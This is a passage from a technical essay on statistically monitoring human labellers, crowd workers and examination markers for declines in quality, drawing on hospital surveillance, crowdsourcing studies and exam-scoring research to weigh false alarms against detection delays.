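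Suppose the weekly disagreement rates of the vendor's 200 raters have this correlation. The standard error of the average is then about 1.8 points, which is √20.9, or 4.6, times what it would be if the raters were independent. A Shewhart chart that ignores the correlation has its upper limit at 21.2%, and an unchanged vendor will cross that limit about one week in four instead of one in 740. The correct limit is 25.5%, which a rise to 22% would usually not cross. Even at ρ = 0.01, a chart that ignores the correlation would raise a false alarm about every 24 weeks.

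Adding raters hardly improves the precision of the vendor's average. At ρ = 0.1, the standard error is 2.2 points with 20 raters and 1.8 with 200, so a developer could check a tenth of the team and lose little precision. Adding weeks of data does help if the shared fluctuations differ from week to week. Sending the same items to two vendors should also help, because a harder batch would then affect both.

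The developer can also measure how much a vendor's average varies in ordinary weeks and base the limits on that. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, did something similar with death rates at 169 hospital trusts in England and Wales. They estimated the extra variation from the data and used an FDR method to account for the large number of trusts. The estimate is less reliable for a new vendor, and one based on six weeks of data could easily be off by a third.

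An average can also hide trouble with a few raters. If five of the 200 begin guessing on half their items, the vendor's disagreement rate rises by less than 0.4 points. Halme and Koivunen describe a method that sums the raters' separate CUSUM totals, so that good work by one rater cannot cancel bad work by another. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, methods that pool evidence like this usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that had to identify the changed streams. With pooling, the developer would learn sooner about a problem at the vendor but would not know which raters' work to inspect.

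### The family doctors

The best-known attempt to monitor many people with CUSUMs followed the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A public inquiry found that he had murdered 215 patients and probably another 45. It asked Paul Aylin, Nicky Best and two colleagues at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring of deaths could work. Their pilot, reported in *Following Shipman* (2003), used annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors.

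A threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations in the death rate flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. A stricter threshold, designed to detect an increase of four, flagged 12, again including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) report in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that the other 11 had a substantial proportion of deaths in care homes, which probably explained their results. If the purpose was to find a murderer, precision was 3% at the first threshold and 8% at the second.

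Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) examined five of the 11 in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*. Death rates among these doctors' patients really were 45% to 139% above the local average, after adjusting for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths also had the highest death rates. Two experienced local doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. For 39 of these patients, the notes contained too little information for either doctor to say whether they would have signed the death certificate. Billett and colleagues call the investigation "time-consuming and costly".

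The charts had detected real differences in death rates, but the doctors' care had not caused them. A longer ARL cannot remove such alarms. The pilot had already allowed for multiple testing and for some unmeasured differences between patients, yet 11 innocent doctors still exceeded the stricter threshold. Avoiding these alarms would have required data on which patients lived in nursing homes. A rater can set off the same kind of alarm when their queue is full of close calls or contested topics. The precision formula at the start of this section does not count these alarms.

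A later system for English hospitals appears to have done better. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016 from charts that track deaths separately for 122 diagnoses and procedures. In a sample of 154 alerts that the national regulator pursued, hospitals found care they could improve in 69%, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected patients. The 69% probably overstates the charts' precision, since a close reading of patient notes might find something to improve at any hospital, and the study had no comparison group. Half of the investigations also found errors in how the hospital had recorded its cases.

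Hospitals found problems with care in 75% of cases with a single alert, but in only 52% of cases with several alerts for the same condition within a year. Similarly, a second alarm about the same rater may have the same innocent cause as the first. The system was also slow. A median of 15 weeks passed between the chart crossing its threshold and the letter to the hospital, long enough for two consecutive six-week labelling contracts to finish.

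### What to do after an alarm

Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using such charts as a screening tool, followed by a cautious, staged investigation. Hospitals in Queensland, Australia, have a graded system. Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker (2007), in *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals*, describe monthly charts of 31 indicators at the state's 87 largest hospitals. A flag at the 30% level leads to a local investigation, and about a third of the hospitals had one within three years. The further a hospital departs from the state average, the higher up the bureaucracy it has to report, according to *An improvement focus in public reporting*. Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* tells reviewers to look back from the flag to find which patients' care to review.

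A developer can do the same with labels. At the original ARL of 20,000, monitoring the 1,000 raters produces about 3.3 alarms a week. After each alarm, the developer holds back the labels the rater has produced since the estimated start of the change and has an expert check about 90 that nobody has checked yet. As calculated earlier, that many checks leave about a 5% chance of each type of error. This adds about 300 checks a week to the 50,000 routine ones. The second stage confirms about 0.73 real declines and 0.13 false alarms a week, so precision rises from 24% to 85%. This is better than raising the ARL tenfold, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the rater to produce more labels.

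The extra checks must be new, because the ones that triggered the alarm are a sample biased toward poor results. They also need to differ from the routine checks. If the rater has been getting harder items or has a wrongly estimated baseline, another 90 expert checks of the same kind will probably confirm the false alarm. The expert could concentrate on clear pairs, or the developer could give the rater some items they already answered before the suspected change.

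If the decline appears real, the developer can ask the rater what has changed, clarify an instruction or move the rater to other work. Removal should come last because it is the hardest step to reverse. Let S be what the developer saves by removing a rater who has declined, and C the cost of removing one who has not. Removal pays on average only if

precision × S > (1 − precision) × C

At a precision of 24%, removing a flagged rater is worthwhile only if S is more than three times C. At 85%, removal is worthwhile unless C is nearly six times S. A developer who removed each rater after their first alarm at the original threshold would lose about 130 careful raters a year, or 13% of the team. Each replacement would have no track record, so their baseline would be uncertain for weeks.

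This calculation leaves out the loss to a rater removed by mistake, who may depend on the income. Mistaken removals would also be more common among some careful raters than others, especially those with harder items or minority tastes. The remaining raters would agree with the expert more often, even if none had become more careful.

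## How often quality falls in long records of crowd work

The last section assumed that 1% of raters decline each quarter. The true rate matters because nearly every alarm would be false at 0.1%, while most would be right at 5%. The best evidence comes from paid workers who described or sorted images and whose work researchers could score.

### Workers who hardly changed

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who annotated Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs. Some workers wrote about 5.4 million short descriptions of parts of images over nine months. Others wrote about 830,000 question-and-answer pairs over three months, and a third group voted on whether those pairs were right, also over three months.

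A description or question-answer pair counted as correct if a majority of other workers judged it true, and a vote did if it matched the majority of three. Hata and colleagues checked 1,000 majority verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2%. Six months later, new workers voted again on 15,000 items and reached the same verdict on 99.3%.

The accuracy figures cover workers who completed at least 100 tasks:

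| Job | All workers | With 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Votes | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Even these small changes may be mostly noise. Each question-and-answer task produced 14 pairs, so ten tasks produced 140. If a worker's accuracy stays at 88%, their scores on two sets of 140 pairs will differ by about 3.1 percentage points on average.

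Early work also predicted later work well. For question writers with at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the team average for everyone. A learning curve fitted to the first 200 tasks cut the error to 1.4 points, but this makes the method look better than it is, because for workers who stopped soon after their 200th task, the last tenth includes some of the tasks used to fit the curve.

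Hata and colleagues conclude that workers are "extremely stable", and that a requester who has identified good workers can use fewer gold questions. A developer who followed this advice would have little need for control charts.

### What the averages leave out

The averages in the table could hide a few serious declines. Hata and colleagues do not count the workers whose accuracy fell sharply, but the spread of the changes allows a rough estimate. For questions and votes, the standard deviation of the changes is about the same as their mean, as in an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, about 4% of workers would have changed by more than 10 points, and perhaps half of those would have got worse. The changes for descriptions are more spread out, and a similar calculation with a longer-tailed distribution gives a share of about 4% for large falls. Sampling noise inflates both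 estimates, so the true share could be between almost none and 4%.

The 100-task minimum also excludes most workers, including 94% of the question writers and 95% of the voters, so it misses anyone whose work deteriorated early and who then left. This matters less to a developer who cares about labels rather than people, because the workers who met the minimum produced 94.5% of the descriptions and about two-thirds of the other work.

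The majority vote also makes carelessness harder to see, because each voter was one of the three whose majority decided the answer. If voters err independently, 88% agreement with that majority implies that each is right about 86% of the time. Someone who guessed on every item would still match the majority about 62% of the time, because their own vote decides the answer whenever the other two disagree.

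In writing tasks, workers could save effort without making mistakes. Hata and colleagues measured variety as the share of two-word sequences that were unique across consecutive tasks. This share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. A few workers ended up writing the same generic but true sentences for almost every image. By the paper's definition, about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers did this, but the definition uses each worker's average variety, so it also includes people who did so from the start. A preference rater who always picks the longer answer is taking a similar shortcut.

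### What the acceptance rules did

Workers might also look stable because they do just enough to get paid. Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 workers, who judged whether descriptions matched images. Each task of 58 judgements included three gold questions, and a worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold questions they had answered correctly. Some workers needed a rating of 96% for guaranteed acceptance and others needed 70%. Within each group, only some workers could see their rating.

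Average ratings were between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, even among workers who needed only 70%, and the threshold had no significant effect. But the gold questions were deliberately obvious (one asked whether a picture of a woman in a white dress showed "a very tall sailboat"), so the ratings are weak evidence of how careful workers were on harder items.

The rules did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below that level. Most of them had probably not become less accurate. A rating of 96% allows only one mistake in 30, and a worker with a steady accuracy of 95% will make two or more about 45% of the time. Still, workers whose accuracy fell would also have been likely to leave, so the records of those who remained would show steadier accuracy than the whole workforce had.

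In the lenient condition, where workers had less reason to leave, some ratings fell below 70% and often rose back above 96%. Some of these drops may have come at the start, when one mistake in three gold questions gives a rating of 67%. The others would be real lapses followed by recovery, which we cannot detect by comparing the start and end of a worker's record.

### Eighteen workers out of 2,571

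The image-sorting record that Mou and colleagues analysed covers a much shorter period, but it can be used to count individual workers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid each Mechanical Turk worker $1.50 to sort 200 small photographs into ten categories, which took about 15 minutes. After every 20 photographs, workers saw an obvious image as an attention check.

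Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 workers and dropped 14 who scored below 75% on the checks, so their published dataset of 511,400 labels covers 2,557 people. Mou and colleagues put the 14 back, because failing the checks can itself be a form of drift. They found that 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%) fell by more than 10 points between halves of the session. Nine of the 14 dropped workers were among these 18, so most of those dropped had declined during the session.

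All 2,571 workers had already shown that they could do the task. According to *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, which uses the same data, they first sorted three practice blocks of 20 images and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75%. With ten categories, random clicking has practically no chance of getting 15 out of 20 right. The workers who were near chance for most of the session must therefore have been careful in practice and become careless soon after the real images began, so an entry test would not have kept them out.

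Chance alone would produce about one of the 18 falls. If a worker is right 94.9% of the time (the average) throughout the session, each half contains 5.1 errors on average, and the difference between the halves has a standard deviation of 3.1 errors. A loss of more than 10 points requires at least 11 more errors in the second half than in the first. The probability of this is about 0.046%, so the expected number of such workers in 2,571 is 1.2.

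That figure is too low, because workers differ and less accurate ones have more variable scores. At 85% accuracy, the probability of such a fall rises to about 1.9%. If workers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, chance would produce four or five large falls; if it is 4 points, chance would produce about six. This leaves 12 to 17 real declines, or 0.5–0.7% of workers. Allowing for the uncertainty in a count as small as 18 widens the range to about 0.2–1%.

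Mou and colleagues count only the workers who got worse. Counting those who improved by more than 10 points would be a more direct test, since chance produces as many rises as falls.

### Lapses, collapses and attention checks

The individual curves are more convincing than the count. Worker 1004 was usually right before and after the twenty-image lapse described earlier, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

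The attention checks did not catch this lapse, since worker 1004 passed 9 of 10. They also missed worker 54, who declined late in the session, partly recovered, and passed 8. Only worker 454, whose accuracy collapsed for good, fell below the 75% standard, passing 6. There was one check for every 20 images, so a lapse of 20 images includes only one check. Even a worker who guessed on the last 40 images would probably pass 8 of the 10 checks.

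Comparing halves also misses some lapses. Worker 1004's lapse came just after the midpoint, so it counted as a fall of about 16 points. If it had begun ten images earlier, it would have lowered both halves equally and gone unnoticed, and a lapse entirely within the first half would have looked like an improvement. The number of workers with a lapse that long could easily be twice the number counted.

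On the other hand, a small loss of care is enough to cause a 10-point fall in this task. A random click is right only 10% of the time, so a worker who guesses on about one image in eight loses 10 points. In the running example for preference labels, the same rate of guessing would lower agreement with the expert by only 3.5 points. Some of the 18 declines would therefore be too small for a chart to detect within a short contract if they occurred in preference labeling.

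### Fatigue, practice and changing standards

Evidence from other records is mixed on whether people get worse during a session. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowd workers and experts judged whether social media profiles were fake. Both groups sped up as they went on. The experts stayed as accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. Hata and colleagues' voters also sped up, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per vote, without becoming less accurate over their time on the job, so speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness.

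The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found that accuracy improved. It analysed decisions by 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case dropped from 74 to 55 seconds.

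In half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so a run of easier cases cannot explain the change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became more reluctant to call women back, rather than better at spotting cancer. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed the change.

These results conflict with those of the mammography workshop described earlier, in which radiologists cleared fewer healthy cases by late morning. The experts in the larger study were treating real patients and chose their own breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment and no patient is at risk. They also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, in which correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The Norwegian radiologists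 may have made the same shift but lost more correct detections.

A chart of the call-back rate would have shown it falling by nearly a third within each long session, even though the experts' work had not got worse. During a shift, preference raters may likewise start to mark more pairs of answers as equally good, then return to their usual standard after lunch. A developer comparing a morning batch with an afternoon one could mistake this for a lasting change.

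The clearest fall over weeks was in the Setswana project, where three students' agreement on the sentiment of tweets dropped from 92 to 60. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the time between the students' labels best predicted agreement, which was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame the fall on the students' other commitments, because the last batch took a month and ran into the end of the semester.

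Another possible explanation is that the students conferred at first, although they were supposed to work independently. All three labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may have been sitting together. Near-perfect agreement on such an ambiguous task would fit that. If so, agreement later fell partly because they stopped conferring. Longer runs of identical labels still suggest that two of them worked less carefully, but one team of three is too small a sample to estimate a base rate.

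### A range for the base rate

Over a 15-minute session, about 0.2–1% of crowd workers lose more than 10 points of accuracy. Over weeks or months on one project, the share is somewhere between zero and 4% of those who stay. There is no usable estimate for workers who leave early or for shifts that affect a whole team.

The risk per session cannot simply be scaled up to a quarter. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week completes the equivalent of 65 such sessions in that time. If each session carried an independent risk of 0.2–1%, 12–48% of raters would lapse at least once. But lapses are probably concentrated among a few people, many of whom would leave before the quarter ended. A 20-label lapse would also contain only one check at the rate assumed earlier, so no chart could detect it.

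The longer-term figure is therefore the relevant one for the charts described so far. If that figure applies to a quarter, the assumed 1% is plausible, but the range is so wide that alarm precision could be anywhere from almost zero to about 55% at an ARL of 20,000 checks.

Image labelling is an imperfect stand-in for preference labelling. *CROWDLAB* (2022), on combining labels from several people, describes the images in Peterson and colleagues' dataset as easy and the agreement as "unrealistically high". *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) adds that the fixed workload and the removal of low scorers kept errors down. Comparing two long answers takes more effort, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified people were often inconsistent when the answers were complex and high-quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers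 discarded 151 of 972 preference judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. This figure counts judgements rather than people and does not show that anybody got worse.

The image records also predate chatbots capable of doing the raters' judging for them. Most of the images had a right answer, so the records are almost useless for estimating how often people's tastes or standards change. In the study of annoying phrasings in research papers, one of the two annotators may have changed standard between batches, while the other's rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the work.

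Preference raters may be steadier in other ways, since vendors can select and train them, and some work on a project for months. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of spoken English tests under four combinations of shift and session length. A similar study of preference raters would help to measure the effect of working hours. Until somebody collects long records of preference labels, 1% a quarter is a reasonable working figure for lasting declines, but a rate several times higher would not be surprising.

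## Control charts tried on crowd workers and examination markers

The detection delays in the running example come from formulas, and real raters may not behave as the formulas assume. A convincing trial would include people whose work really got worse, independent evidence of when it did, and a count of the alarms raised about everyone else. Such trials are hard to find. Researchers have tried statistical quality control on examination markers since about 1999 and on crowd workers since at least 2010, but the best-documented studies use stored labels, simulated scores or, in one case, a single invented worker.

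### A sampling plan for crowd workers

Kern, Thies and Satzger (2010), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human-based Electronic Services*, used a sampling plan that Harold Dodge developed for production lines. The plan checks every result a worker submits until i in a row are correct. It then checks only a fraction f of the results, and returns to checking all of them as soon as a check finds a mistake. Each mistake found is replaced with a correct result.

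Other workers did the checking. The system sends an item to one extra worker at a time and stops when the leading answer is at least 99% likely to be right, given each worker's past error rate. If two workers with error rates of 5% agree, their answer is 99.7% likely to be right, which is enough to stop. If two workers with error rates of 10% agree, the likelihood is only 98.8%, so the system asks a third. If the workers disagree too much, the item goes back to the customer.

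For the trial, 36 workers on Mechanical Turk typed out 1,176 handwritten words in 2 hours and 40 minutes, with ten workers per word. Kern and colleagues then replayed the stored answers under different settings. When the system checked every word, it needed 2.25 workers per word and reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a plain majority vote among nine workers. Adding the sampling plan reduced the work to 1.52 workers per word. With a target of at most 5% errors (i = 6 and f about a quarter), the final error rate averaged 4.9% over ten runs, and six runs met the target.

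The system missed a stricter target of 2.5%. In several cases, most workers read a word differently from the person who wrote it, for example "five" instead of "fine", so the vote confirmed the mistake. A vote among preference raters would also confirm any misreading of the guidelines that the whole team shared.

The trial did not test how the plan handles a worker whose accuracy declines. Kern and colleagues did not look for such workers, and each worker typed only about 330 words on average, all within a few hours and after passing a ten-word test. They did not count false alarms either, but we can estimate from the settings that a worker with a steady error rate of 5% would send the plan back to full checking about once every 90 results. This kind of false alarm does little harm, since it leads to about seven checks and nobody questions the worker.

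The plan would require much more checking with preference labels. A careful rater in the running example disagrees with the expert on 20% of checks, so the plan would return to full checking about every 34 labels and would check 56% of the rater's work overall. If the rater began to guess on half the items, that share would rise to 82%. The plan would also overwrite every label that failed the check, including those that reflected a minority taste. Kern and colleagues say their method works only for tasks with a "well-defined optimal result".

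### Deciding whom to remove

Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2017), in *An online statistical quality control framework for performance management in crowdsourcing*, used control rules to decide whether to keep or "evict" each worker. They tried the framework on one real dataset and report that it helped maintain accuracy. But removing workers who had always been poor would help as much as removing those who had declined. A developer would also need to know how many of the evicted workers had changed, and how many were careful workers who had a bad batch.

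The same researchers later designed a system called DedupCrowd, described in Saberi, Hussain and Chang (2019), *Quality Management of Workers in an In-House Crowdsourcing-Based Framework for Deduplication*. Its workers are contact-centre staff who judge whether two customer records are duplicates. After each batch, the system estimates each worker's error rate by combining gold questions with Joglekar and colleagues' agreement formula. It then compares this rate with a weighted average of the worker's errors to date.

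A worker whose error rate is within the limits stays. If it is outside them, the system applies three more rules:

- whether the rate is also outside a wider pair of limits
- whether the previous batch was outside the first limits too
- whether the rate moved too far between the two batches

Breaking any of these leads to eviction. Saberi and colleagues argue that using several rules reduces wrongful evictions. It does so compared with evicting everyone who breaks the first rule, because the other rules can only prevent evictions. But they can also prevent the eviction of workers whose performance has declined, and Saberi and colleagues measure neither effect. They demonstrate the method on one invented worker, who breaks the first rule in the fourth batch but stays, and is evicted after the fifth.

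The design has weaknesses that a trial on real declines would probably have exposed. The limits work in both directions, so the system can remove a worker for suddenly improving. The average also includes the batch under test. By the fifth batch, each of the five batches has a weight of about 18%, so a gradual decline shifts the limits too. A worker who makes many mistakes at a steady rate can stay indefinitely. The worked example also gives the standard deviation of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.26 as 0.014, but it is about 0.076. Limits based on the smaller figure would be about five times too narrow.

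If too few workers remain (30% is the paper's example), DedupCrowd brings back those with the lowest error rates, partly because the agreement formula needs at least three people. But a difficult batch is also likely to get many workers removed at once, so a developer would do better to investigate the items before removing anybody.

### Signals that need no correct answer

Gold questions and votes cover only some of a worker's labels, but a labelling site can record behaviour, such as time spent, on all of them. In *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Feldman and Bernstein (2014) tested whether fifteen such traces could reveal a drop in the quality of a worker's output. Borrowing from control charts, they treated the traces as a time series. They call the results preliminary and see "a high potential" for detecting drops in real time, which is encouraging but doesn't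 establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, later built three models that use behavioural traces to predict whether a label is correct and how accurate a worker is. Predicting accuracy is a slightly different problem from detecting a change in it. A model may learn that fast workers are usually less accurate and still fail to detect when a slow, careful worker becomes careless. It also needs correct labels to learn from. In preference work, the developer would have to train it on agreement with an expert, and it might learn to flag unusual tastes.

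*Dynamically monitoring crowd-worker's reliability with interval-valued labels* monitors workers who give a range instead of a single answer. A preference rater might, for example, put the chance that answer A is better at between 60% and 80%. The method calculates each worker's correctness, confidence, stability and predictability over a moving window of recent labels. Of these four measures of reliability, only correctness requires a known answer.

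In experiments on four benchmark datasets, giving reliable workers more weight improved the accuracy of the combined labels, and the monitoring flagged "possible attackers". Counting false alarms would require knowing which workers really were attackers. The method could also miss lazy raters who give the same narrow range every time, because they might look both confident and stable. Choosing the window length involves the same compromise as choosing λ in a moving average.

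### Seeded answers in examination marking

Examination boards have monitored human judgement for much longer than AI developers have. They need to, because equally good essays should get the same score even if one marker is tired. A common method is to seed the marking queue with answers that experts have already scored. These look like ordinary work to the marker, and supervisors compare the marker's scores with the experts' scores.

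*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how this worked in a 2017 English test taken by about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories. Markers needed a four-year degree. They learned a scoring guide (a rubric), studied sample answers for every score, and completed practice sets with feedback. They then had two attempts to qualify by matching the expert score on at least seven of ten answers. Seeded answers made up 5% of the scoring, the same rate as the running example's 50 checks in 1,000 labels. A second marker independently scored 15% of answers, and supervisors audited the work of markers whose results raised concern.

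The study covers 1,329 markers and 644,670 scores on seeded answers, or about 485 per marker. Scores ran from 0 to 2 and differed from the expert score by 0.15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38, which implies that markers matched the expert exactly about 86% of the time. A marker who guesses among the three scores would match the expert score a third of the time, so guessing on half the answers would reduce the match rate to about 60%. Roughly 30 seeded answers would distinguish these two rates with a 5% chance of each type of error. In the running example, detecting the same loss of care takes more than 90 expert checks. The difference comes partly from having three scores instead of two choices and partly from the rubric, which makes careful people agree more.

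The markers did not become more or less accurate as a group over time, but individual accuracy varied significantly from day to day. Ordinary control limits assume that a person's error rate is constant unless the person has changed, so this kind of variation causes extra false alarms. If a careful rater's true disagreement rate varied from week to week around 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the Shewhart chart described earlier would raise a false alarm about once every 50 weeks instead of once every 400. For a team of 1,000 raters, that would be about 20 false alarms a week. A developer can avoid many of these by estimating each rater's normal variation and widening the limits, but real declines would take longer to detect.

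Some answers were considerably harder to mark accurately than others, while differences between teams, test questions and markers explained relatively little of the variation in accuracy. A monitor should therefore record which seeded answers each person received, just as the risk-adjusted charts for surgeons recorded each patient's risk.

Even a real collective shift may have little effect on final scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company and has an interest in this result, but the effect may have been small because the opposite shifts offset each other. That would not happen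 in a preference dataset if all its raters began to favour longer answers.

### Recalibrating the markers

Testing organisations also try to prevent drift. Before every shift, markers typically must pass a calibration test, which is a shorter version of the test that first qualified them. A marker whose standard has moved since the previous day can correct it before scoring more answers.

However, short tests are not a very good way to decide who should work. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* cites earlier research that found qualification tests generally unreliable, largely because they often consist of no more than two sets of ten answers. The problem would be worse for preference raters. If a developer required agreement with the expert on seven of ten comparisons, a careful rater who agrees 80% of the time would pass 88% of the time, and a rater who guesses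 on half the items but is equally careful on the rest would pass 51% of the time. With two attempts, their chances of passing would rise to 99% and 76%.

Recalibration may still help by reminding raters of the guidelines, and a CUSUM can combine results from several days. But it can't replace seeded checks, because raters know they are being tested and may concentrate only for the ten comparisons in the test. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, qualification results predicted later accuracy but experience and education did not, so a developer who is short of checks would learn more from a rater's test results than from their CV.

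### Harsher, less accurate, or using the scale differently

Much of the research on markers concerns severity, or how harshly they score. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated markers' severity in five successive periods of scoring an essay for the Golden State Examination. Markers drifted towards the mean, with harsh markers becoming more lenient and lenient ones harsher. The drift was real, but the study was about estimating severity and giving feedback, not how often a control chart would raise a false alarm.

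Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduced drift. They gave feedback to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their markers, and planned to compare the results with a control condition. The comparison failed, which they attributed to contamination among the table leaders. A developer who tests feedback on half of a vendor's raters could have the same problem if one team leader supervises both halves. Assigning whole teams to each condition would reduce the risk but require more teams.

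*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) studied the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American students take for possible university credit. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. This confirms that individual markers can change within one examination, but it does not validate an alarm, since a test at the usual 5% level would flag one in 20 unchanged markers by chance. A related report, *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007), examined whether having markers score the same benchmark essays would make drift easier to detect. Shared essays make it possible to distinguish a harsh marker from one who was given weak essays.

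Myford and Wolfe used a multifaceted Rasch model. In a common form, the log odds of giving an essay score k instead of the score below it are

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − b − s − t_k

Here θ is the quality of the student's work, b is the difficulty of the question, s is the marker's severity and t_k is the extra difficulty of reaching score k. If s increases, every essay gets lower scores.

Severity has no such effect on a choice between two answers. A harsh rater takes the same amount off both, so the gap between them stays the same:

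(r_A − s) − (r_B − s) = r_A − r_B

The most thoroughly studied form of marker drift therefore has little relevance to simple preference labels, though it matters if raters score each answer separately. Changes in how raters use categories are more relevant, because many preference projects ask how much better the chosen answer is. A rater may keep choosing the same answers but start to call them "slightly better" instead of "significantly better". A chart of the strength ratings could detect that change, which a chart of choices would miss.

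### Control charts for examination scores

Omar (2010), in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*, notes that researchers in educational measurement had briefly investigated statistical process control as early as 1999, but only the CUSUM. Omar added two Shewhart charts, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation, and illustrated them with real and simulated ratings. The standard deviation chart is useful because a marker who stops giving very high and very low scores may keep the same mean. It adds nothing for a two-way result such as agreement or disagreement, because the mean determines the standard deviation. For example, if 20% of a batch are disagreements, the standard deviation must be 0.4.

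Researchers at the testing organisation ETS have applied similar ideas to human and automated scoring together. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, investigated several ways to monitor essay scores over time and across testing programmes, aiming to detect changes in severity early enough to correct them. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, extended this to spoken answers, using Shewhart charts to monitor human markers and the automated system SpeechRater.

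Having both series helps explain an alarm. If human and automated scores fall together, the students' answers may have got worse, but if only the human scores fall, the markers have probably become harsher. A developer could similarly have a fixed language model judge the same comparisons as the raters. But a fixed model can misjudge answers from a newer model, and Wang and von Davier recommend monitoring the automated scores too. These papers give stronger evidence that testing organisations find control charts practical than that the charts detect real declines with few false alarms.

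### Rescoring old answers

Another way to detect drift is to have current markers rescore answers from an earlier round. The answers have not changed, so any difference in the scores should come from the marking. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, explain why simply comparing the old and new scores can still give a false alarm.

The problem comes from choosing the old answers by their first score. Suppose markers passed 80% of answers in the first round and failed 20%. Marking is a little inconsistent, so if they scored everything again by the same standard, 10% of the passes would become fails and 40% of the fails would become passes. The overall pass rate would stay at 80%, because there are four times as many passes as fails. The table shows what happens when today's markers rescore 100 of these answers with no change in standard.

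| How the board chose the answers | First scores | Passes that become fails | Fails that become passes | Apparent change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the first scores | 80 passes, 20 fails | 8 | 8 | None |
| Equal numbers of each score | 50 passes, 50 fails | 5 | 20 | Up 15 points |

In the second row the markers appear to have become more lenient. The paired t-statistic is about 3.1, well above the usual cut-off of about 2, so the board would probably retrain markers who had done nothing wrong. Boards have a good reason to choose answers this way, because a proportional sample may contain too few rare scores to show where markers are misapplying the rubric. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, combines the two designs.

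The solution is to compare like with like. Donoghue and Sgammato take the answers that first received a given score and look at what a second marker gave them during the original round. They compare those second scores with today's scores for answers that started at the same level. In the example, the original second markers would also have passed 40% of the fails, so the test correctly finds no change. To get one result for all the score levels, they calculate

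E = Σ w_k(x̄_k − ȳ_k) / √(Σ w_k² s_k²)

For answers first scored k, x̄_k is the average second score from the original round, ȳ_k is today's average, s_k is the standard error of the difference, and w_k is that score's share of the original round. If nothing has changed, E is approximately standard normal.

They tested this method and several others in 78,750 simulated conditions, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The ordinary paired test had far too many false alarms when the design called for equal numbers of each score. The corrected tests had average false alarm rates between 1.2% and 2.2%, whatever the design, lower than the usual 5%. The weighted test above did best, with an average detection rate of 79% across the conditions in which something had changed. Tests that used only the order of the scores were almost as good.

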